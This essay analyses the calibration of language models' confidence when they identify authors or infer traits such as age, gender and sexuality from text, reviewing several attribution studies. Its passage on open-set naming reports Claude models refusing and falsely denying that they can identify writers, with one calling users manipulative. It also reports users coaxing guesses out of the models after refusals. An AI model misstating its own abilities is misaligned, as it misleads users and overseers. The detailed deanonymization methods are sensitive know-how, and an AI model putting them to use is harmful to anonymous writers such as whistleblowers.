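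| Threshold | Size from the example scores | Same field: average size | Same field: recall | Random: average size | Random: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.00 | 42.4% | 1.00 | 68.6% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.09 | 44.5% | 1.03 | 69.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.95 | 61.6% | 1.82 | 84.1% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.95 | 61.6% | 1.82 | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2.14 | 63.7% | 2.10 | 85.2% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.97 | 76.6% | 2.84 | 91.7% |
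| 0.9 | 4 | 3.92 | 88.0% | 3.79 | 95.7% |

At a threshold of 0.5, recall is 22 points lower with same-field distractors, but the average set is only 0.13 candidates larger. The difference in set size is no greater at thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

We can roughly estimate how much the sets should have grown. With random distractors, Qwen ranked the true author first for 68.5% of papers, second for 15.9%, third for 7.2%, and fourth and fifth for about 4% each. A forecaster who knew only these rates could use them as the probabilities for the five places on every paper and be calibrated. Its sets would have one member at a threshold of 0.5 and two at 0.8. With same-field distractors, the rates were 42%, 19%, 15%, 12% and 12%, which would give sets of two at 0.5 and four at 0.8. Qwen's average set size at 0.8 went from 2.84 to 2.97.

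The sizes also show roughly what probability Qwen usually gave its favourite. With random distractors, one name was nearly always enough to reach 0.4 but usually not enough to reach 0.5. Assuming that the scores add up to one, Qwen must have given its favourite between 40% and 50% on most papers. This was much too low, since the favourite was right 68.5% of the time. With same-field distractors, the harder condition, the favourite again usually got between 40% and 50%, which was about right given its accuracy of 42.3%.

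Llama 3's figures are even more regular. With Semantic Scholar distractors, its average set sizes at the seven thresholds were 1.00, 1.00, 1.83, 1.83, 2.00, 2.84 and 3.84. Two fixed lists of scores would reproduce these averages to within 0.01: 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for five papers in six, and 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 for the rest. Other mixtures could produce the same averages, so this doesn't prove that Llama 3 used two fixed lists. But its recall at 0.7 equals the share of papers for which it ranked the true author first or second, so the set at that threshold must have had two members for nearly every paper.

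Harder distractors did not widen Llama 3's sets either. Its recall at 0.5 fell from 57.7% with Semantic Scholar distractors to 51.5% with OpenAlex ones, while its average set size fell from 1.83 to 1.78. At 0.8 and 0.9 the sets shrank by 0.04.

The scores did spread out in one experiment, where Qwen revised Llama 3's predictions over several rounds. The average set size at 0.8 grew to 3.84, and the share of papers with the true author in first place fell to 35.3%. The abstracts were as informative as before, so the wider distribution came from the procedure. Gloire and Mitra describe the extra round as introducing hesitancy without new information.

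So the order of the names gave information about the author, but the scores added little. Testing whether the network's underlying distribution over the candidates was equally insensitive to difficulty would require token probabilities or repeated answers.

### Errors in the same study

To support the opposite conclusion about difficulty, Gloire and Mitra cite an average set size of 2.78 for OpenAlex distractors at a threshold of 0.5. Their results table instead lists 2.78 at a threshold of 0.6, followed by 2.00 at 0.7. These two sizes can't both be right, because raising the threshold can only add candidates to a set. The 2.78 is most likely a misprint for 1.78, the size at 0.5, since recall is identical at 0.5 and 0.6.

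The human comparison is also unusable. Twenty researchers each judged five papers, using the same kind of list. They put the true author first 11% of the time and last 39% of the time, when random guessing would have given 20% for each. A bias toward famous names or a scoring mistake could produce results this bad. Qwen's 42% is about twice the rate for guessing, though Gloire and Mitra present it as a nearly fourfold improvement on people. At a threshold of 0.5, the average set had 1.94 members for people and 1.95 for Qwen, which does not support their conclusion that models concentrate their probabilities more than people do.

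Their calibration figures also conflict. They give an expected calibration error of 0.30 for Qwen. Elsewhere they give 0.057 for Semantic Scholar distractors and 0.082 for OpenAlex ones, without naming the model. An error of 0.30 is hard to reconcile with a favourite that usually got between 40% and 50% and was right 42% of the time. The two smaller values are more plausible, and we would expect the rise from one to the other if accuracy fell while the scores stayed the same.

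They also report an AUROC of about 0.67 for Qwen and 0.68 for Llama 3. This version of AUROC measures how often true authors receive higher scores than distractors, not whether the models were more confident on the papers they got right.

Gloire and Mitra's scores are verbalized probabilities, since they prompt the model to write a score for each name and their example scores are ordinary decimals. In one passage, however, they call the scores log-probabilities.

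Gloire and Mitra state that both models' training data ends in 2023, before any of the test papers appeared. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, late enough that its training data could include text from the first months of the test period. The researchers removed papers that had preprints from before 2024, but this wouldn't exclude a 2024 paper that Qwen saw in training. Llama 3 came out in April 2024 and did almost as well, so any such overlap probably explains little of the result.

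### Scores for longer lists

Newer models have scored candidates from much longer lists, but researchers have used the scores to sort candidates, not as probabilities. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) tried to link 298 unsigned peer reviews to papers the reviewers had written. The median review had 414 candidate papers from the same research area. A statistical model compared the texts and picked the 20 best candidates. A language model then read the review alongside one candidate paper at a time, including its authors' reply to their own reviewers, and gave a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the paper was to be the reviewer's work.

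When Wang and Luo combined both sets of scores, the right paper ranked first for 34.6% of reviews with GPT-6 Luna, 44.3% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 56.4% with GPT-6 Astra. Guessing would be right for 0.5%. The shortlist contained the right paper for only 67.4% of reviews, and the system with Astra ranked it first in about 84% of those.

The language model scores each candidate separately, so its 20 scores need not add up to any particular total. Read as percentages, they should add up to about 67 on average, because the right paper is on the shortlist about 67% of the time. Wang and Luo didn't need the scores to reach that total, because they rescaled them within each shortlist to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before combining them. This discards the absolute level, so multiplying all 20 scores by ten would not change the rescaled scores. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to make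 9.2% of the judgements, and Wang and Luo filled in the shortlist's average score for these.

The statistical model in the same system does produce a posterior. It starts from equal priors, adds up weighted measures of similarity for each candidate, and applies softmax to the totals. Wang and Luo measured in bits how much this improved on an even split. A gain of one bit means that the probability of the right paper doubles on average (as a geometric mean). Content gave a gain of 1.12 bits and writing style 0.43. After an AI system had heavily paraphrased the reviews, the gain from content was still 1.09 bits, but the gain from style fell to 0.17. The same calculation would work for the language model's scores once they were converted into a distribution.

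Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give the best evidence that a model's written confidence can separate right choices from wrong ones when the list of candidates is long. After removing names and links, they tried to match 987 people's LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 users of the forum Hacker News. For each profile, a search found the 100 most similar accounts, Grok 4.1 Fast chose one or abstained, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the two belonged to the same person and gave its confidence. The clues were largely biographical, such as jobs and interests, so the experiment only partly tests whether models can recognize someone's writing.

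The researchers accepted only matches above a high enough confidence threshold. They correctly identified 45.1% of the people, and 99% of the accepted matches were right. When they used only the search and measured confidence by the gap in similarity between the top two accounts, they identified only 4.4% at that precision. When GPT-5.2 reasoned less, they identified 36.0%. Grok had already chosen the account, so the extra reasoning must have helped by improving GPT-5.2's judgement of the match.

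Lermen and colleagues call this stage "calibrate", by which they mean choosing a confidence threshold that gives the desired precision. Like AUROC, the result depends only on how GPT-5.2's confidences rank the matches. The 99% is the precision of the accepted matches as a group. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 gave each match a confidence of 99%, or that such a confidence would have been correct.

The precision also depends on how many of the people have an account on the list. All 987 people had one, and Lermen and colleagues warn that if few people did, most guesses would be wrong. Suppose only one person in 100 has an account on the list, and the same threshold accepts a wrong account for 1% of those who have none. Among 10,000 people, there would be about 45 correct matches and 99 false ones, a precision of 31%. Nothing would lead GPT-5.2 to lower its confidence in these matches unless someone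 told it how rare true matches were.

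## Experiments on the writer's age, gender and other traits

The jobs and interests that linked LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts also give clues about a writer who isn't on any list. Guessing traits such as age, gender or location from a text is called attribute inference. Here the candidates are the possible values of a trait, such as "male" and "female". Population statistics often give the share of people with each value, so a researcher can check a model's answers against a sensible prior.

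### Ranked guesses about Reddit users

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for up to eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, which is known for hook turns.

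The prompt instructed the model to reason step by step and then give its three best guesses for each trait, in order, but didn't request a probability. The study's certainty scores, from 1 to 5, came from the researchers who labelled the profiles by hand. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. First-guess accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income.

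These rates would make poor probabilities for new texts. The researchers left out the tenth of the labels that they were less than "quite certain" about, and GPT-4 would probably do worse on writers whom people find hard to judge. The 95.2% also overstates the model's ability, because over a quarter of the labels are for sex, which has only two options.

A ranking also doesn't show how close the candidates were. For income, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 87% when its second guess counted too, and it tended to put "low income" ahead of "no income". The ranking would look the same whether GPT-4 found the two almost equally likely or strongly preferred the first.

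Later systems infer far more traits. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes GPT-4 agents that inferred an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user, with reported accuracies between 85% and 100%. At 90% accuracy, such a profile would contain about nine errors, so a confidence estimate for each attribute would help readers tell which ones are doubtful.

### Probabilities read from tokens

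The 2024 post *Language Models Model Us* scores probabilities read from GPT-3.5's output tokens, not ones the model stated. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 about 300 words from essays on a dating site, asked a question such as whether the author was male or female, and told it to answer with a single word. They then read the token probabilities of the possible answers and took the correct answers from the users' own profiles.

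The table compares GPT-3.5's Brier scores with those of a forecast that uses the population shares as its probabilities for every writer. The scores range from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Trait | Population shares | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, recalibrated | GPT-3.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 86% |
| Education | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 82% |
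| Age (up to 30, or over) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 66% |
| Sexuality | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 67% |

GPT-3.5 identified the writer's sexuality correctly 67% of the time, although answering "straight" for everyone would have been right 93% of the time. With a prior of 93 to 7, "straight" is the better guess unless a gay or bisexual writer would be more than 13 times as likely as a straight writer to produce the essay. GPT-3.5's token probabilities seem to reflect clues in the essays far too much and the prior too little. The model also sometimes gave 100% to a wrong answer, which would make its log score infinite.

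The researchers recalibrated the probabilities with isotonic regression, which maps them to observed frequencies without reversing their order. This improved the scores for gender, age and sexuality but hardly changed accuracy, so the main problem was that the probabilities were too high or too low. The improvement may be overstated, because the post reports a score of 0.31 for age, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who is right 67% of the time on a two-way question like this can't expect to score below about 0.33.

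The post treats the token probabilities as the model's beliefs about the writer. It doesn't test whether GPT-3.5 would have written similar percentages, or whether its activations held the same information. Later researchers studied the second question using probes for users' traits.

### Default answers and missing probabilities

In *Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling*, Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to infer a singer's gender and ethnicity from song lyrics. They defined ethnicity as one of six world regions and translated all the lyrics into English, partly to remove grammatical clues to gender. The best model, Mistral Small 24B, was right 76% of the time on gender and 44% on region, compared with 50% and 17% for random guessing. In the prompts they describe, they asked for labels, and sometimes for keywords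 and an explanation, but not for probabilities.

Most of the models named North America too often, even though the test set had equal numbers of songs from each region. They were more likely to name it when they rated a song as having few cultural references (correlation −0.31). Lafargue and colleagues suggest that North America is the default answer and that models choose another region only when they find clear clues.

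This kind of default resembles a strong prior. It would have suited the original collection, where most songs were by North American singers, and a model can't account for the researchers' balancing of the sample unless the prompt mentions it. Single labels also exaggerate the effect. If a model gave North America 30% and Oceania 25% for every Australian song, it would name North America every time. Under one type of prompt, Gemma 12B never named Oceania and Llama 8B never named South America. Asking for probabilities would have shown whether those regions were nearly as likely as the ones named or had almost no probability.

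Explicit clues often overcame the default. The models chose Oceania only 9% of the time for songs by Hayley Westenra, a singer from New Zealand, but 90% of the time for the one song that mentions a New Zealand river. A model can also identify a clue and still give it too little weight. Qwen 7B's response to a Shakira song placed a river from the lyrics in Colombia, but then gave the song's poetic style as a sign of European influence.

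In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect sensitive traits in Reddit comments and found that they performed better in some communities than in others. A correction that calibrates a model's probabilities on one forum may therefore fail on another.

### Estimating how many people fit a description

Researchers can combine probabilities about traits to estimate how many people could have written a text. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) call this number *k* in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*. It equals the size of a population multiplied by the probability that someone in it has all the traits the text mentions.

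Their method, BRANCH, has a language model put the traits in order and decide which earlier traits each one depends on. The model then estimates a percentage for each step from its general knowledge, and a program does the arithmetic. One of their examples is a 26-year-old woman from Italy who is autistic and has social anxiety. Suppose there are 300,000 Italian women of that age and 1% of them are autistic (both figures are invented for this illustration). Zheng and colleagues put the rate of social anxiety at 50% among autistic people, so the calculation is:

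*k* = 300,000 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 1,500

When OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned without BRANCH, it used the general rate of social anxiety, 10%, as if the two traits were unrelated. In this example, that would give a *k* of 300.

If each of the 1,500 women were equally likely to have written the post, the posterior probability for any one of them would be 1 in 1,500. But some will be much more likely than others to write on Reddit in English, so *k* is only a rough measure of how hard the writer is to identify.

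With BRANCH, o3-mini came within a factor of five of the researchers' own figure for 72.6% of texts, compared with 59.1% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In the example, treating the traits as unrelated would by itself cause an error as large as that margin. Zheng and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with BRANCH five times on each Reddit post in the test set. When the five estimates varied less, 86.1% of the averages were within a factor of five, compared with 48.6% when they varied more. This is evidence of discrimination, meaning that the amount of variation helps separate more accurate estimates from less accurate ones. The researchers call it good calibration, but they didn't compare stated confidence with a success rate. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) uses BRANCH in a system that rewrites prompts to protect privacy.

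### Three exam answers

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), by the independent researcher Brianne Lee, most directly tests the probabilities that models state about a writer's traits. It uses three short handwritten answers to an extra-credit question about happiness in a college biology exam, written by a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man.

The teenager's answer is formal and abstract. He observes that people understand happiness differently and won't commit to saying whether he is happy. The woman finds happiness within herself and lists some everyday comforts, while the man jokes about hockey tickets. Lee chose this set because the youngest writer sounds the most mature, which runs against stereotype.

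Lee ran 1,081 sessions with six models and excluded six that contained duplicated responses. In four of the six conditions, the model matched the three answers to the labels "17M", "28F" and "45M", using each label once, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. These four conditions differed only in the background given in the prompt. The blind prompt gave none, one prompt mentioned a community-college biology final, one mentioned a written survey, and one reminded the model that writers adapt to their audience. In the fifth condition, Lee asked for ages without supplying labels, and in the sixth, Lee asked for a percentage for every label.

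The first three columns of figures below come from the blind condition. The correlations pool all four matching conditions.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Errors on the teenager's answer | Correlation of confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | about 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% | −0.21 |
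| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 81% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% | about 0 |

Random guessing would get a third of the matches right on average. The three matches in a session depend on each other, because assigning one answer to the wrong writer forces at least one more error, so Lee compared whole sessions with chance. Grok's results looked like random matching. GPT-4o got all three matches wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, compared with 14 expected by chance, so it was making a consistent mistake. DeepSeek's average was slightly below chance, though Lee treats this as only suggestive.

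GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence (64%) was close to its accuracy (63%), but it was no higher on correct matches than on wrong ones. It was therefore no more useful for picking out correct answers than a constant 64% would have been.

The negative correlations mean that Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Even the strongest correlation, −0.27, is modest, and with only three texts, it could result from how a model handled just one of them. For example, GPT-4o's correlation could be negative simply if it gave its highest confidence to the hockey answer and usually attributed that answer wrongly to the teenager. DeepSeek's confidence had a standard deviation of only 5 points, so there was little variation that could correlate with correctness.

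DeepSeek's answers varied much more than its confidence. In 42 blind sessions, it attributed the teenager's text to the woman 25 times, the man 13 times and the teenager four times. Its confidence of about 88% also overstated its consistency, since its most common answer came up in only 60% of sessions. The order of the texts changed between sessions, which may explain some of the variation.

### How a stereotype leads to misplaced confidence

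According to Lee, models cited cues such as emotional maturity and stage of life for the teenager's answer. In Bayesian terms, this stereotype is that the likelihood of a formal, hedged answer is higher for adults than for teenagers, which may well be true on average. If each adult were three times as likely as the teenager to write such a text, equal priors would give posteriors of 43% for each of the two adults and 14% for the teenager. A model with these correct probabilities would still name the wrong writer here.

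The models placed too much confidence in the stereotype. If a model gives one label 88% and splits the rest equally, then with equal priors its answer implies that the text is about 15 times as likely to come from the chosen writer as from either of the others. A few sentences about happiness can hardly justify that. The other two answers add some evidence, but they are just as short. The exam setting weakens the clue further, since students of any age have a reason to write formally for a teacher.

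A stereotype needn't account for all of the excess confidence, because some researchers also blame training methods that reward preferred answers.

After most of the matching sessions, Lee revealed the true writers and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek's explanations used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 sessions, far more often than any other model's. Yet DeepSeek was the least accurate and most confident model in the blind condition, so naming the bias afterwards was no sign that it had judged the evidence well. Because each session started afresh, DeepSeek could not apply these explanations to later answers.

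### What the full distributions show

In the sixth condition, the models gave a percentage for all three labels on each answer. Entropy measures how spread out these percentages are. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the labels, which gives 0 bits if one label has 100% and 1.585 bits if all three are equal.

| Model | True label ranked first | Mean probability of the true label | Mean entropy |
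|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 58.8% | 1.34 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 61.4% | 0.98 bits |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 47.6% | 1.25 bits |
| Grok 4.5 | 27% | 30.6% | 1.29 bits |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 34% | 34.3% | 1.34 bits |
| DeepSeek V4 | 18% | 25.0% | 1.11 bits |

Claude ranked the true label first 99% of the time, so its average confidence in its top choice was also about 59%. This 40-point gap doesn't establish that Claude was underconfident, because all of these answers concern the same three texts. A calibrated model that gave its top choice 59% on each of a hundred different puzzles might solve the same 59 every time it was asked. Claude's 59% may therefore have been reasonable given so little evidence, even though it solved this particular puzzle reliably.

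DeepSeek gave the true label an average probability of 25.0%, less than the 33.3% it would have given by splitting its probability equally among the three labels. No calibrated model could average below 33.3% over a large and varied set of texts. Suppose a calibrated model always gives its first, second and third choices 60%, 30% and 10%. Its first choice is correct 60% of the time, its second 30% and its third 10%, so the average probability it gives the true label is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. This sum of squares is smallest when the three probabilities are equal, at 0.333.

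Grok's 30.6% is also below this minimum. On these texts, both models' distributions were worse than an even split. DeepSeek's average log score must have been at least 1.39, compared with 1.10 for equal thirds. Lee picked texts that would mislead a reader who relied on stereotypes, so these results don't show that DeepSeek would do worse than an even split on ordinary writing.

Entropy measures how spread out a model's percentages are. It doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so by itself it can't show whether a model is calibrated. Claude and GPT-4o had the same average entropy, 1.34 bits, so a user who saw only that figure would have had no reason to trust one more than the other. But Claude ranked the true label first 99% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 34% of the time.

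Over many texts, a calibrated model's average log score, in bits, equals its average entropy. DeepSeek's log score was at least 2 bits and its entropy was 1.11, so it was overconfident on these texts. Claude was probably underconfident. If it gave the true label a probability close to 59% each time, its log score was about 0.8 bits, well below its entropy of 1.34.

Asking for a distribution also made some models less confident, as their entropies show. A model that gives one label 88% can't have an entropy above 0.65 bits. DeepSeek's entropy averaged 1.11 bits, so its top label got at most about 73% on average, down from 88% in the blind condition. For GPT-4o, the average fell from 86% to at most 62%. The texts were the same, so the format of the question must have affected the stated confidence.

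### Whether the added background counts as evidence

Claude's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when the prompt said that the answers came from a community-college biology final, but stayed at 94% when the prompt called them answers to a written survey. Reminding the models that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. With the reminder, Claude got all 72 matches right. Neither the exam label nor the reminder had a detectable effect on Grok, GPT-4o or DeepSeek. The survey label raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 25% to 46%, and Lee doesn't explain why.

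None of this background should change the prior. Each label belongs to exactly one answer, so it doesn't matter how many community-college students are 17.

The exam setting could reasonably change the likelihoods. If students of all ages write formally in exams, formality is weaker evidence of age. A 17-year-old already taking a college course may also write better than most teenagers. Both points weaken the stereotype, so they should have helped Claude or at least done no harm. Lee suggests Claude may have read the description of the setting as a claim about the people in it, but Lee didn't test this.

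Claude's confidence doesn't suggest proper updating either. If the label had only made the evidence less clear, we would expect confidence to fall along with accuracy. But confidence had a standard deviation of only 7 points across the four matching conditions. The exam condition supplied a third of those answers, so a 25-point fall there would have produced a much larger spread.

The reminder that writers adapt their style to their audience adds no facts about the three writers, so a model that had already considered this should not have changed its answer. The reminder could still be a hint, because people are more likely to mention this when the style is misleading. A model might therefore reasonably infer that the obvious match is wrong.

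Any instruction that weakens a model's association between formality and age will help on texts chosen to contradict that association. A fair test would give GPT-5.6 Sol the same reminder with texts where the oldest writer is the most formal. If its accuracy fell by 21 points on those texts, the reminder would only have replaced one bias with another.

GPT-5.6 Sol also refused to assign any labels in 15 sessions, 12 of them with the exam label. Some of its replies said that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample.

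Without the labels, every model did much worse on the teenager's answer. Lee counted an estimate as correct if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. Gemini was correct 33% of the time, Claude 26% and GPT-5.6 Sol 17%, while the other three never were. The prior over ages matters in this condition, so a model could consider 17 quite plausible and still give an older age as its best estimate. We therefore can't infer from these failures how much probability a model gave to the true age, but they do support Lee's view that success at matching came partly from ruling out the other two labels.

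Lee presents the work as a case study. The 1,075 usable sessions repeat the same three answers, so they improve the estimate of how each model treats those answers but give little evidence of how it would treat others. The study also didn't compare the models with people, who might make the same mistake with the teenager's answer.

Lee, the study's only author, reports catching by hand two errors made by AI tools used in the work: an altered answer key and an invented quotation. Other researchers can check the analysis against the published model outputs, but they can't check the writers' ages against the signed exam answers because the originals have been lost.

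## Naming the writer without a list of candidates

When Lee removed the three labels, every model did much worse on the teenager's answer. Removing the list matters even more when the answer is a name, because the model has to come up with the right name itself. In this task, called open-set attribution, the writer could be anyone, including someone who appears nowhere in the model's training data.

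In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, that Claude Opus 4.7, then a new Anthropic model, could identify her as the writer of a text without a list of candidates. From 125 words of an unpublished draft about a political television series, it named her as the most likely author, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. Piper used a private mode with memory switched off, and a friend got the same result on his own computer.

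Patrick Stevens, who calls himself "one of the most minor Internet personalities", repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are* (2026). He gave Opus 4.7 a new description of a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had hardly mentioned online, and it reliably named him. Yet he reports that the model "really strongly believes that it's incapable of completing the task", and that some people had to encourage it to answer.

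One user of a web forum had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came mostly from recognizing the subject matter. Another asked Opus 4.7 for a probability distribution over possible authors. It gave the correct author the highest probability, but that probability was less than half.

The next version, Opus 4.8, refused far more often. According to one user's paraphrase, it said that it couldn't do the task and that anyone who claimed earlier versions could was mistaken or manipulating it. When it did guess, it never named Stevens. Another user spent four turns persuading it to guess, but its first twenty names didn't include theirs, although Opus 4.7 had succeeded with the same prompt. Opus 4.8 had already named that user from 500 words of a different unpublished post, however, so its claim that it couldn't do the task was also wrong.

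A model that writes "I can't identify people from their writing" is in effect giving a probability near zero to any name it might offer. If it then names the right person, that statement was wrong. The model may have learned to write such sentences from training on privacy or on admitting ignorance, rather than from any record of how often it succeeds. The reports don't show whether Opus 4.8 lost some of the ability or learned to withhold it. One forum user suggested comparing an open model before and after its assistant training, by having the base model continue a post that ends in "Posted by". The token probability of the author's name would show whether the base model can supply the name when the assistant writes that it can't.

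None of these cases gives a success rate. People who write a lot online are more likely to run the test, and more likely to tell others when it works. If 1,000 people tried it and the model named 30 of them, readers might hear only about those 30. Piper also tried the test on friends who had published little under their own names, and the model failed to identify them. For one friend's text, Opus 4.7 named two other members of the same chat channel, including Piper. So it sometimes names Piper for texts she didn't write, and we would need to know how often before treating her name as strong evidence.

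The rest of the conversation can also affect the guess. One reader of Piper's article first got other names for her text and noticed that most were writers listed in the reader's own account settings. After the reader deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. In Bayesian terms, the list had acted like a prior. Stevens's prompt may have had a similar effect, because in it he told the model that it had consistently identified the writer before, which is evidence that the writer has published enough to be recognizable. Even so, Stevens never got his name from the introduction alone.

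### Success rates on 18,677 texts

Measuring how often models can name a writer requires a sample that wasn't chosen for their successes. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested five models on 18,677 texts from six sources in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). The largest set is 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. One of the researchers had been a program chair of the conference and ran this part alone, so the others never saw the reviews. Six people also contributed 398 of their own reviews. The reviewers' identities had never been public in either set, so no model could have memorized who wrote which review.

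The other four sets are journal reviews, research papers, stories and Reddit comments, all made public after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026, after the researchers had collected these texts, but its stated knowledge cutoff is June. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorized them, though a cutoff may not cover the later stages of training.

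The models had no candidate list, writing samples or web access. The prompt told them to name the author even when unsure. They first listed the features that pointed to an author, with a quotation and a strength rating for each, then weighed the evidence and identified the deciding factor. Finally, they gave a confidence from 0 to 1 and a single name.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 named the author |
|---|---|
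| ICML 2020 reviews | 55% |
| Reviews contributed by six people | 56% |
| Reviews for *Nature* and related journals | 78% |
| Research papers on language processing (any co-author counts) | 46% |
| Reddit comments (username) | 31% |
| Stories by authors with over a million ratings on the book site Goodreads | 100% |
| Stories by authors with no Goodreads profile | 4% |

The figures for journal reviews and papers exclude texts that Pangram, an AI-writing detector, labelled as AI-generated. Only 15 stories were by authors with over a million ratings. On the ICML reviews, Opus 5.5 was right 49% of the time, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%.

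Random guessing without a list of candidates would almost never name the right writer, so even a 5% success rate is far above chance. The rate depends heavily on whose writing is in the sample. Fable 5.2 named the user behind 79% of comments in a C++ programming forum and 13% in an anthropology forum.

Some of this success comes from obvious clues. Fable 5.2 named 80% of journal reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. Knowledge of who works on a topic also helps. For 34 recent papers, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 only the title and abstract and asked it to name two people working on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 53% of the time. With the full text and the usual question, it was right 76% of the time.

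The models' refusal rates depended on how the researchers accessed them. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the ordinary programming interface. This is another reason not to treat a refusal as evidence that a model can't name the writer.

### How much the confidence tells us

On the public texts, Fable 5.2's average confidence was 17%, and it was right 27% of the time, so it was underconfident overall. Its confidence was still a good guide to which answers were right. It stated 25% or more on a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. If *x* is its accuracy on the other three quarters:

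0.25 × 0.87 + 0.75 × *x* = 0.27

*x* = (0.27 − 0.2175) ÷ 0.75 = 0.07

Accepting only the answers at 25% or above would keep about 81% of the correct names and only 4.5% of the wrong ones. This split alone gives an AUROC of about 0.88. By contrast, the scores in Gloire and Mitra's experiment with five candidates hardly changed with difficulty.

The averages also show that Fable 5.2 was far too cautious about the confident quarter of its answers. Its mean confidence across all answers was 17%, so even if it had written 0% on the other three quarters, it could have averaged at most 0.17 ÷ 0.25 = 68% on the confident quarter, at least 19 points below its accuracy there. If it averaged 7% on the others, matching how often they were right, it averaged only about 47% on the confident quarter.

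Someone who knew these results could correct the numbers by reading "25% or more" as about 87%. A model that has learned to describe this task as nearly impossible might write a low number even when it has the right name, so the low figures may be a milder form of Opus 4.7's denials.

About one in eight confident answers is wrong at the 25% threshold, although Desai and colleagues describe such answers as "almost always right". That is a high error rate if the answer exposes a whistleblower or a hostile reviewer. They also report that wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence made up 0.3% of all answers for Fable 5.2, 0.4% for Opus 5.5, 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

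These percentages are shares of all answers, not just the confident ones, so a model that never gave 80% confidence or more would score a perfect zero. The error rate among DeepSeek's confident answers was probably high. If DeepSeek was right about 5.4% of the time, as on the ICML reviews, almost half of its answers with at least 80% confidence would be wrong, even if they included every correct answer.

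The public set may also make it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones. It includes 770 journal reviews that Pangram labelled as AI-generated, and the models correctly named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of these. If the confidence results cover them, some of Fable 5.2's discrimination could come just from assigning low confidence to reviews that read like AI output.

The 87% also depends on what share of the writers the model can name. Suppose it named the writers of only 20 out of 1,000 texts correctly, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers as well as before. It would give a probability of 25% or more to about 16 of the 20 correct names and about 44 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 27% of its confident answers would be right. Anonymous posts by people who publish little could be closer to this example than to the study's sample.

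### Five answers to the same comment

Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on each of the Reddit comments. Its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but the names it gave often changed. It gave the same answer all five times for 32.6% of comments. It was right all five times for 25% and wrong all five times for 63.2%.

This means 7.6% of comments got the same wrong answer every time. So when all five runs agreed, the name was right 25 ÷ 32.6 = 77% of the time. When they didn't all agree, a single run was right only about 8% of the time. Agreement between runs is therefore a useful sign that a name is right, but treating the share of runs that gave the name as its probability of being right would give 100% when the accuracy was 77%.

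The repeated runs also give a rough test of faithfulness. All five runs gave the same name for 32.6% of the Reddit comments, so any two runs must agree at least that often. If a model's stated confidence matched its consistency, it would average at least 33% on these comments. Fable 5.2's stated confidence averaged 17% over all the public texts. The Reddit comments are only part of that set, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that Fable 5.2 understated how consistently it chose a name as well as how often it was right. A proper test would compare the stated confidence for each comment with the share of runs that matched.

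### Familiarity with the author

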